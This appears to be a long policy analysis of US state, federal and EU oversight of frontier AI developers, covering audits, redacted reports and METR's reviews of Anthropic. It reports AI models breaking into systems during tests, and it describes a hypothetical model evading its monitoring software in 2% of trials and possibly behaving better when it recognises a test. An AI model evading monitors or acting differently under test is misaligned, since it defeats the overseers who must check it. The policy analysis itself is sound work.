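DIGIT will probably begin operating without detailed regulations. No proposed rule seems to have appeared by early December, and New York normally allows the public 60 days to comment on one, though agencies can adopt emergency rules faster. On 1 January, developers will have to decide for themselves what "in detail" means and how long a summary should be.

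DIGIT hired its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that he had been head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake and teaches compliance at Fordham Law School. His background is well suited to checking whether companies follow their own procedures, but DIGIT will need other people to judge whether a model could have failed a given test. Because developers pay DIGIT's costs, money should be less of an obstacle than it is for the EU's AI Office, but developers are trying to hire the same specialists.

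DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office's first annual report is due in 2028, a year after California's.

Attorney General Letitia James announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, which was still hiring. Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and lend technical expertise to other investigations. It will also handle digital scams, chatbots' responses to suicidal users, and AI-generated intimate images. Those problems produce victims who complain, so the unit may deal with them before it looks into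 a confidential summary that merely seems odd. James's office had already publicised a whistleblower portal for technology workers in September.

Spangler (2026) reports in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* that the state also plans a centre for "independent" testing of frontier AI systems. The RAISE Act gives such a centre no right to access a developer's models. It could test models the public can buy, but would need the developer's cooperation to test a model that only the developer's staff use.

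In late October, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the original Act, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill to expand it, known as the RAISE Act 2.0. According to *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026), developers would have to report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated, and state-licensed examiners would evaluate their safety practices and risk assessments. DIGIT could limit the computing power that a developer used for training or automated research, and the Attorney General could ask a court to halt dangerous activities. The bill would apply to companies that had spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, so, like the June 2025 bill, it would cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue.

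The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January because it lapses with the current Legislature. In November, Hochul said that AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address, according to *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* (Wilson, 2026).

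## Independent audits that were dropped, and the one Illinois enacted

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York considered the same requirement in 2025, but legislators in both states removed it before passing their bills. The Illinois auditor will check whether a developer kept its promises and reported truthfully, but doesn't have to decide whether the developer's models are safe. State officials will receive only a redacted copy of the findings.

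### The clauses that California and New York dropped

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required annual audits, but only from 1 January 2030. The auditor would have assessed whether a large developer had followed its published safety rules, and whether those rules were clear enough to judge compliance. The developer would have had to give the auditor everything it produced to comply with the law and anything else the auditor reasonably needed, and the Attorney General would have received a high-level summary. Legislators removed the audit requirement in early September 2025, less than a month before Governor Newsom signed the bill.

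As introduced in March 2025, New York's RAISE Act would have required audits much sooner, starting the day the law took effect or 90 days after a company first qualified as a large developer. The auditor could have seen unredacted material. The developer would have published a redacted report and sent it to the Attorney General, who could have asked for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required.

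S6953-B, the version of the RAISE Act that both houses passed in June 2025 and Governor Hochul signed in December, contains no audit requirement. The requirement had therefore already been dropped when the March 2026 amendment removed a good deal more from the Act. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* lists third-party audits among the duties in the bill that legislators sent to Hochul, but it probably relied on a summary of an earlier draft.

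Two months after that amendment, State Senator Andrew Gounardes tried to bring audits back with a separate bill, New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026). It went to committee and will lapse when the current Legislature's term ends.

| | SB 53, July 2025 version | RAISE Act as introduced | Illinois Act | New York S. 10373 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits start | 2030 | When the law took effect | 2028 | Soon after enactment |
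| Auditor can see | Anything reasonably necessary | Unredacted material | Anything reasonably necessary | Anything reasonably necessary |
| Officials can see | A high-level summary | Redacted report; almost all of it on request | Redacted report | The whole report, on request |
| Status | Clause removed September 2025 | Clause removed by June 2025 | Enacted July 2026 | In committee |

### What the Illinois auditor has to check

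Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Most of the Act closely follows the California and New York laws. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the rules on frameworks and audits start a year later, according to Wilson Sonsini. Latham & Watkins says the audit duty has "no analog in California or New York law."

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A company that hired its auditor in December 2028 might not publish a report until the spring of 2029.

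The audit covers compliance with section 10 of the Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes this as the section on frontier AI frameworks. The section begins with those frameworks, but it also requires developers to send internal-use summaries to the state and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, the auditor must consider whether a confidential summary misled the state. This duty, which nobody in California has, may be the most useful part of the Illinois law.

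Reports of critical safety incidents come under section 15, so the audit doesn't cover them. The Act doesn't require the auditor to look for unreported incidents, but an auditor who found an unreported loss of control in the logs might mention it, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with section 10, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and identify the methods and information the auditor used. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

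The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. That surely covers test logs and internal messages. It is less clear whether "materials" extends to running the model or interviewing engineers. Auditors normally expect to talk to staff, and a company that refused would look bad, but the Act does not expressly require it to allow this. The company can also make auditors work on its premises, restrict what they copy or write down, and bind them to confidentiality.

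The Act's rules on auditor independence are short. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. The developer chooses the auditor without state approval and may choose the same one every year. The Act doesn't expressly stop an audit firm from selling the developer other services, or an auditor from taking a job with the developer soon after the audit.

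### The copy that officials receive

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency-management agency. The rules on what it can redact and how it must justify redactions match California's.

The Act gives both offices access to the report "upon request", subject to the redactions that the developer may make for the public. An official who asks will probably receive the version already on the company's website. DLA Piper also finds no explicit right for any state body to see an unredacted copy.

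Legislators seem to have expected officials to have the full report occasionally, because another clause exempts any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" either office from the state's freedom-of-information law. A developer could volunteer one, or the Attorney General could try to subpoena it under another law. The developer has to keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model plus five years, so it should be available to subpoena during that time.

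This is weaker than New York's original clause, although the two are otherwise very similar. The difference matters most when the auditor has found something wrong. For example, the auditor might write that a company skipped a promised test of one internal system, and the company might redact the description of that system as a trade secret. Officials would know that the company had broken its framework but would have trouble judging how serious the breach was. The limits on redaction are themselves in section 10, so a later audit could find that the company had removed too much.

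### What a clean audit would mean

An auditor can find that a company complied fully with the Illinois Act even if its models are dangerous. For example, a framework might commit the company to extra safeguards once a model scores above 50% on a test of biological weapons knowledge. If the company's newest model scores 48% and is released without the safeguards, the auditor can confirm the score and report that the company followed its framework. The Act does not require the auditor to assess whether 50% was a sensible threshold or whether the test measured the right thing.

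The ban on misleading statements brings the auditor somewhat closer to judging safety. If the company told Illinois that the model posed little risk, the auditor has to consider whether that statement was materially misleading, which requires some view of the risk. But the Act has the same good-faith exception as California's, so the auditor could accept the company's view without agreeing with it.

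Audits might give developers one more reason to keep their frameworks vague. Gounardes's bill would have required auditors to report where a framework needed more clarity and detail, and to compare their findings with what the company had told the public and officials. Illinois requires only recommendations on how the company could improve its compliance, though an auditor could use these to ask for clearer promises.

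### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

No company has yet undergone an Illinois audit, so the best evidence on what outside review adds comes from voluntary reviews. The evaluation group METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times since 2025. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. The argument covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one slightly more capable overall than any the company had released.

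*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that the company was right and the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because the models keep getting more capable, the reviewers may not agree with Anthropic for long.

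The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After seeing them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. The public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has a long appendix on that monitoring, but an official who studied it carefully could still have overestimated how well the monitoring worked. The same could happen to an official in Illinois who reads a redacted audit report.

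A second case concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. In August, the company told the public that the effect was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied 1.97. The public statement sounded much more definite than the private one, though it wasn't false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

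Preparing for outside reviewers can also reveal incidents that a company missed. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff assembling material for METR came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

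All this is limited evidence for compulsory audits. The October review was a fairly light check of part of one report by one organisation, with Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text, though it did neither. Reviewers can find weak arguments and awkward facts by reading a company's own report, but they can't find a test log that contradicts it. METR acknowledged after its first review of Anthropic in 2025 that it had taken many claims on trust, and that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game them.

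METR had much better access for its study of research speed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR, as they would have had to trust Anthropic without the study.

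Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents inside the companies. All four volunteered, so these reviews are little evidence of how an audit would go at a company that didn't want one.

### The case against compulsory audits

Critics of outside auditing often first point to a shortage of qualified auditors. METR's study of research speed took about 27 person-weeks and covered one question at one company. Illinois will require a broader audit of every large developer every year. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, the Illinois Act makes no exception for a company that can't find a qualified auditor.

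The shortage of auditors is much easier to overcome because the Act requires them to check compliance rather than judge safety, which takes fewer rare skills. Somebody has to understand the tests, but an ordinary auditor can check whether a committee met, whether it saw the results before a release, and whether the company sent its summaries on time. Companies are already drawing on different kinds of expertise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, alongside METR. The Act also gave auditors nearly eighteen months to prepare, and a guaranteed market should attract more of them.

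Another objection is that nobody has agreed how to do this work. The Illinois Act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", but those were written for financial accounts and don't cover how to test an AI model for hidden goals. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

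Cotra's point is a strong argument against asking auditors to certify that a model is safe. It applies less to Illinois's audit, which mostly compares what a company did with what it wrote down. It still applies when an auditor has to decide whether a statement about risk was misleading. Two competent auditors could read the same evidence and disagree, and with the evidence redacted, nobody else could tell who was right.

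The security objection to audits is that they give more people access to valuable secrets, and that an audit firm with several clients could pass information between them. Illinois addresses most of this concern by letting companies keep the material on their premises and control note-taking. A developer that already trusts thousands of employees with its systems would not add much risk by admitting a handful of auditors under stricter rules. Publishing the findings is riskier, so there is reason to redact the public copy, but that risk is a poor reason to redact the copy sent to the Attorney General.

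The cost of an audit seems a minor problem for the companies the law covers. Ten specialists working on one for half a year, at $500,000 a year each, would cost $2.5 million, or 0.5% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. The time of the engineers who answer the auditors' questions might well cost more. Smaller frontier developers don't need an audit.

The hardest objection to answer is that the company chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor who reports serious failures may lose that client and worry potential ones. Financial auditing has long had this problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal, and Congress then restricted the services that auditors can sell to clients and created a board to inspect audit firms. The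 Illinois Act contains no such restriction and creates no such board.

Refusing payment, as METR did for its study of research speed, helps only partly. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check the company. He points out that METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with AI lab staff. He writes that accountants with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

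Gyges is right about METR's authority, since it has only the access that Anthropic grants. But he seems too quick to conclude that its work is no meaningful check. METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and the October review was also critical. Anthropic has since improved the terms in an arrangement announced on 15 October, which gives six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can redact only narrow categories of information agreed in advance. METR can also publicly criticise a redaction, a right that Illinois doesn't give its auditors.

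A law could remove much of the conflict of interest by having the state choose the auditor. Illinois already divides the cost of administering the Act among large developers, and it could collect auditors' fees the same way. A company that audits itself has a larger conflict of interest than any auditor it might hire, so the objection about payment is mainly an argument for changing how companies obtain auditors.

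### Proposals to license the auditors

Several proposals would have the government license auditors but let companies choose among them. Under Gounardes's bill, developers could have picked any financially independent verifier until 2029, and then only one accredited by New York's new AI office. The office could have revoked accreditation, decided how much access verifiers needed, and barred their staff from working for a developer for a period after leaving. The RAISE Act 2.0, which Gounardes also sponsors, would also rely on state-licensed examiners.

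California State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025. The original bill would have let the Attorney General license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over harm their models caused. Developers would therefore have had a reason to seek certification, but a lax certifier could have protected a careless developer from lawsuits by the people it had injured. The bill doesn't seem to have become law before the two-year legislative session ended in November 2026, so a legislator would have to introduce it again.

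Congress has not passed a licensing scheme either. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", which large developers would hire to perform audits. The pending FRONTIER and MONITOR bills also rely on such organisations. Virginia has enacted SB 384, which only requires state officials to study whether a similar system would be feasible.

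A federal scheme could replace the Illinois audit without an amendment to the Illinois Act. The Act lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state's emergency-management agency has designated as equivalent. The agency can designate one only if it requires independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's.

Until 2028, Illinois can't fine a company that dismisses its auditor, but most large developers will probably have some experience of outside review by then. Developers are hiring auditors to meet the White House's end-of-year deadline, and Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

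## The same misleading report under each law

Larkfield is an invented company with $20 billion in annual revenue and offices in San Francisco, New York and Dublin. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice. It has trained a new model but has not released it. The training used 3×10^26 operations, three times the American threshold and 30 times the European one. For six months, engineers in all three offices have used the model to write code for Larkfield's products.

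Larkfield's safety team gave the model 200 chances to get around the software that monitors it, and the model succeeded four times. The company writes in its reports to officials that it found no material risk.

A 2% failure rate matters a good deal in a model that works all day. A model doing 50,000 tasks a day would still evade monitoring about ten times a day if it did so only a hundredth as often in ordinary work as in the trials. But Larkfield might sincerely think those evasions harmless, and "no material risk" is partly an opinion, so the statement is harder to punish than an invented number.

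### The executive order, if the draft rule had taken effect

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have learned of the model from Larkfield's quarterly email, because the draft rule covered any training run above 10^26 operations.

Larkfield would not have had to assess the risks of internal use, but it would have had to answer questions about red-team results. The draft in the Federal Register (2024) defined red-teaming to include looking for "undesirable system behaviors", which covered the 200 trials. If Larkfield had answered a question about results with "no material risk", BIS could have sent the answer back as incomplete. Larkfield would then have had to admit the four evasions or invent a figure, and prosecutors can disprove a figure much more easily than an opinion.

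This might not have worked, because BIS was to send its questions after a company gave notice of a training run, and Larkfield might have answered them before it ran the trials. The draft's introduction mentioned quarterly updates to earlier answers, but the text of the rule did not require them. When Larkfield planned its next model, BIS would probably have had another chance to ask.

BIS could have subpoenaed the trial logs, inspected Larkfield's offices and questioned the safety team under oath. If the Defense Production Act had lapsed, BIS would have kept these powers for two more years, according to govinfo's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*.

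It is less clear whether officials could have tested the model or sent an auditor, since the Act mentions neither. But the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which also uses the Act, lists audits as a way to enforce it in the online Code of Federal Regulations. BIS could have tried to write a similar clause.

To punish the statement, prosecutors would have had to prove that someone at Larkfield knowingly and wilfully lied. The Act's maximum fine is $10,000, which Larkfield earns in about 16 seconds. A general sentencing law, 18 U.S.C. 3571, would raise the company's maximum fine to $200,000 under the Act and $500,000 under the federal false-statements law, or to twice its gain from the crime if that were more. Larkfield's executives would worry mainly about prison terms, which could be up to one year under the Act and five years under the false-statements law.

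### The EU AI Act

The AI Office should know about the model, but Larkfield could argue that it has no duty to report the model. The Act defines a provider as a company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market. Larkfield fits that definition less clearly for this model than for its older ones. The Commission's guidelines cover internal use that is essential to a product, and Larkfield's engineers write product code with the model. If that use counts as essential, Larkfield should have notified the Office within two weeks of knowing that the model would pass the threshold, and sent a Model Report when its engineers started using the model.

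If Larkfield took the opposite view, it would send the Office nothing about the risks of internal use, so it would not have lied to the Office. The Commission would have to learn of the model some other way and then ask about it. Article 91 expressly lets the Commission demand the trial logs, but Larkfield would search for them itself and could again dispute that the Act covers the model.

The Commission would do better to repeat the test, as Article 92 allows. If the model evades monitoring 2% of the time, 200 trials would give officials about a 98% chance of seeing it do so at least once, and 50 trials would give them a 64% chance. They would need the same version of the model and similar conditions, and a model that recognised the test might behave better than usual. Officials could appoint outside experts for this work, but they have no express power to have an auditor examine Larkfield's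 past records.

The Commission could fine Larkfield for a misleading answer if the company gave it intentionally or negligently. Larkfield's own safety team had recorded the four evasions, so the company would struggle to show that its answer was neither intentional nor negligent. According to the European Commission's summary of Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which for Larkfield is $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue.

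### California's SB 53

California's Office of Emergency Services would probably realise that Larkfield had an internal model, because the company must send an internal-use summary. But SB 53 doesn't require the summary to include the model's name, its size or the number of people using it. If Larkfield wrote one summary covering all its internal models, the Office might not notice that one of them was new.

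Larkfield has to report on the risk of internal use because it assessed that risk. It doesn't have to file an incident report about the four evasions, since SB 53 excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some other kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

The Office couldn't compel Larkfield to produce the logs. The Attorney General could subpoena them under general California law, but would first need to learn that they were worth requesting. Under SB 53, neither could test the model or send an auditor.

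In court, Larkfield's lawyers would argue that "no material risk" was an honest judgement, and that four evasions in a test hurt nobody and fell far short of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The Attorney General would reply that anyone reading the summary would assume the tests had gone well. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. A California judge could apply the same reasoning, and Larkfield would then probably have to show that the omission was reasonable.

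The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of Larkfield's revenue. Larkfield would normally have sent two summaries in six months. If both were misleading, it could owe $2 million.

### New York's RAISE Act

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement, apart from Illinois's audits. Once New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, the results for Larkfield would indeed be close to those under California's law.

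New York's AI office, DIGIT, would know that Larkfield operated frontier models in the state because the company would have to file a disclosure statement. The statement doesn't have to list those models unless DIGIT requires it, so DIGIT would also depend on the internal-use summary that Larkfield would have to send.

DIGIT might be able to write a rule requiring the trial logs, but Larkfield could challenge it. The Attorney General could use section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which covers repeated or persistent illegality. Two misleading summaries might count as repeated illegality, but investigators would need a reason to suspect that the summaries were misleading. The RAISE Act gives nobody a right to test the model or send an auditor.

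New York's Attorney General would have to prove the same things as California's. The first false summary could cost Larkfield $1 million and the second could cost $3 million, which is 0.015% of its revenue. Even the original Act's $30 million maximum would be 0.15% of its revenue.

### If Larkfield never ran the test

Suppose Larkfield never ran the 200 trials or assessed internal use in any other way. It would then have no assessment to summarise in California or New York, and the two offices might never hear of the model. Larkfield's safest option would be to say nothing. If it still wrote that it had found no material risk, the sentence would be literally true but misleading.

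BIS would still have known about the model, since the draft rule applied to training. But Larkfield could have truthfully replied that it had not tested for evasion, and the draft gave BIS no power to require it to. In the EU, if the Act covers the model, failing to evaluate it is a breach in itself. The Commission could also run the test itself, so it has the clearest way to discover the 2% rate.

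Demands for records would be less useful because there would be no logs. Missing logs are good evidence against a company that claims to have run a test, but Larkfield's statement makes no such claim. Officials would learn more by questioning the safety team under oath about what it had done. BIS could have done that, and both state Attorneys General can do it under general law, but the Commission can't compel Larkfield's engineers to talk.

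Larkfield might be easier to punish in the two states. If its published framework promised such trials, the Attorney General would only have to show that Larkfield hadn't run them. Whether a risk was material wouldn't matter, and the good-faith exception wouldn't apply. The maximum penalties would stay the same. If the framework promised nothing so specific, Larkfield might not have broken any rule by staying silent.

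### If Larkfield had released the model

Releasing the model would have changed little under the draft federal rule. In the EU, it would remove Larkfield's best argument, because Larkfield would clearly be the model's provider. It would have to give the AI Office a Model Report, but the minimum of five random samples from the test would include none of the four evasions about 90% of the time.

In California and New York, Larkfield would have to publish a transparency report when it deployed the model, summarising the assessments it had made under its framework. Giving the model only to outside evaluators wouldn't count as deployment in either state. After a release, Larkfield's employees could read the report, and outside researchers could run their own trials. The researchers might still fail to reproduce the result, because the public version could have extra safeguards and they would have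 to build their own monitoring software for the model to evade.

A public statement would also expose Larkfield to consumer-protection law. At California's maximum of $2,500 for each misled customer, penalties for 240,000 customers would match the EU's $600 million. That isn't many customers for a popular chatbot, although a judge would be unlikely to impose the maximum for every one.

### The answers compared

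In this table, "express" means the power or duty is in the instrument itself or, for the executive order, in the draft rule or the Defense Production Act. "Borrowed" means officials would have to use a general law. "Trust" means they would depend on Larkfield's word or cooperation.

| | Executive order with draft rule | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would officials learn that the model exists? | Express: notice of training | Express, if the Act covers the model | Trust: summary need not identify it | Trust, unless DIGIT requires a list of models |
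| Must Larkfield report internal-use risk? | Express for red-team results, when BIS asks | Express, if the Act covers the model | Express: summary of any assessment | Express: summary of any assessment |
| Could officials demand the test records? | Express: subpoena or inspection | Express: Article 91 | Borrowed: Attorney General's subpoena | Borrowed: Attorney General's subpoena, given some reason for suspicion |
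| Could they test the model or send an auditor? | Express for inspecting records; trust for testing, unless a model counts as "property" | Express for testing; trust for an audit of past records | Trust | Trust |
| What must they prove? | Borrowed: a knowing and wilful lie | Express: intent or negligence | Express: a materially misleading statement, not made reasonably and in good faith | Express: same as California |
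| Maximum penalty | Express: $10,000 and a year in prison; borrowed: five years | Express: $600 million (3%) | Express: $1 million (0.005%) per violation | Express: $1 million, then $3 million (0.015%) |
| If Larkfield never ran the test | Trust: no results to report | Express: Commission can run it | Trust: no summary due | Trust: no summary due |
| If Larkfield released the model | Little change | Express: Model Report due | Express: public report; borrowed: consumer law | Express: public report; borrowed: consumer law |

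The result in the California column may become the usual one in the United States. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus that developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it. According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed the state laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

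### Whether it is reasonable to trust the reports

Supporters of the state laws argue that officials know too little about frontier models to write detailed rules for them. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compared the laws of California, New York and Illinois in October. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. Brookings, another think tank, describes disclosure as a way to gather the information that later AI policy will need. In their Carnegie report, Singer, Bateman, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may be stuck with rules that don't work, and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

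These are good reasons to begin with disclosure, but weaker reasons to leave disclosures unchecked, since misleading reports would give policymakers bad evidence for the next law. Policymakers can rely on unchecked reports only if companies have some other reason to be accurate. Under SB 53, that reason would have to be mainly their reputation, the risk that an employee will reveal the truth, and the threat of a lawsuit.

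Fines provide very little of it. Suppose, in the invented case, that admitting the four evasions would make Larkfield withdraw the model from its engineers for repairs, at a cost of $50 million. If the company cared only about money, it would lie unless the chance of discovery multiplied by the fine exceeded $50 million. At the EU's maximum fine of $600 million, a chance of discovery above about 8% would deter it. In California, lying would save Larkfield money even if discovery were certain, because the fines for two misleading summaries could total at most $2 million.

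The damage to Larkfield's reputation could be much larger than the fine. With a one-in-twenty chance of discovery, honesty would be cheaper if Larkfield expected to lose more than $1 billion in total when caught. That is 5% of its annual revenue, and a software company could lose that much if its business customers stopped trusting it. So a careful executive might well tell the truth even without fearing the fine.

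Whistleblowers could make discovery more likely. If 20 employees knew about the trials and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting the misleading summary, the chance of discovery would rise to about 18%, and a loss of roughly $275 million would be enough to deter the lie. The real chance may be lower, because the employees have the same managers and lawyers and own shares in the company, so their decisions aren't independent. Those who ran the trials may also never see the confidential summary.

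The developers' recent record supports both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly admitted embarrassing incidents in the summer of 2026. An article in Fortune (2026) credits them for this, but notes that neither company detected its incidents when they happened and that nothing guarantees they will disclose the next one. Even an honest company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. California has sued OpenAI, so the threat of a lawsuit is real, but Larkfield's model has harmed no outsider who might prompt an investigation.

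Deterrence also assumes that somebody at Larkfield decides to lie, and perhaps nobody does. The safety team might write that the model evaded monitoring in four of 200 trials, with no harm done. A manager might shorten this to "low risk", and a lawyer might change that to "no material risk". Each edit looks defensible, and nobody involved feels dishonest. A larger fine might prompt the lawyer to check the original result, but concern for reputation wouldn't help much if everyone believed the summary was fair. An outsider who could read the log would spot the problem in a few minutes.

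Trusting the developer seems fairly reasonable when a model is on public sale, because outsiders can test it and the company knows they can. Trust is much harder to justify when the model is unreleased and the summary is confidential. Larkfield's reputation is then at risk only if one of a few insiders talks or an official happens to ask for the right document.

Governor Newsom has since proposed going further than SB 53. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that his plan of 18 November would add mandatory third-party oversight, baseline safety standards, emergency shutdown powers and a cap on AI systems improving themselves. Third-party oversight could give California an express power to check Larkfield's summary, but only if the overseer could read the trial logs as well as the company's account of them. Newsom leaves office in January, so the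 Legislature and the next governor will have to decide whether the overseer gets that access.
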